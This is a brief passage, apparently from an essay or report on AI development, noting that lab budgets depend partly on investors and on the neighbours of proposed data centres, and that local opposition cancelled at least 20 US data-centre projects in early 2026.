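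The budget depends partly on people outside the laboratories, including investors and the neighbours of proposed data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.
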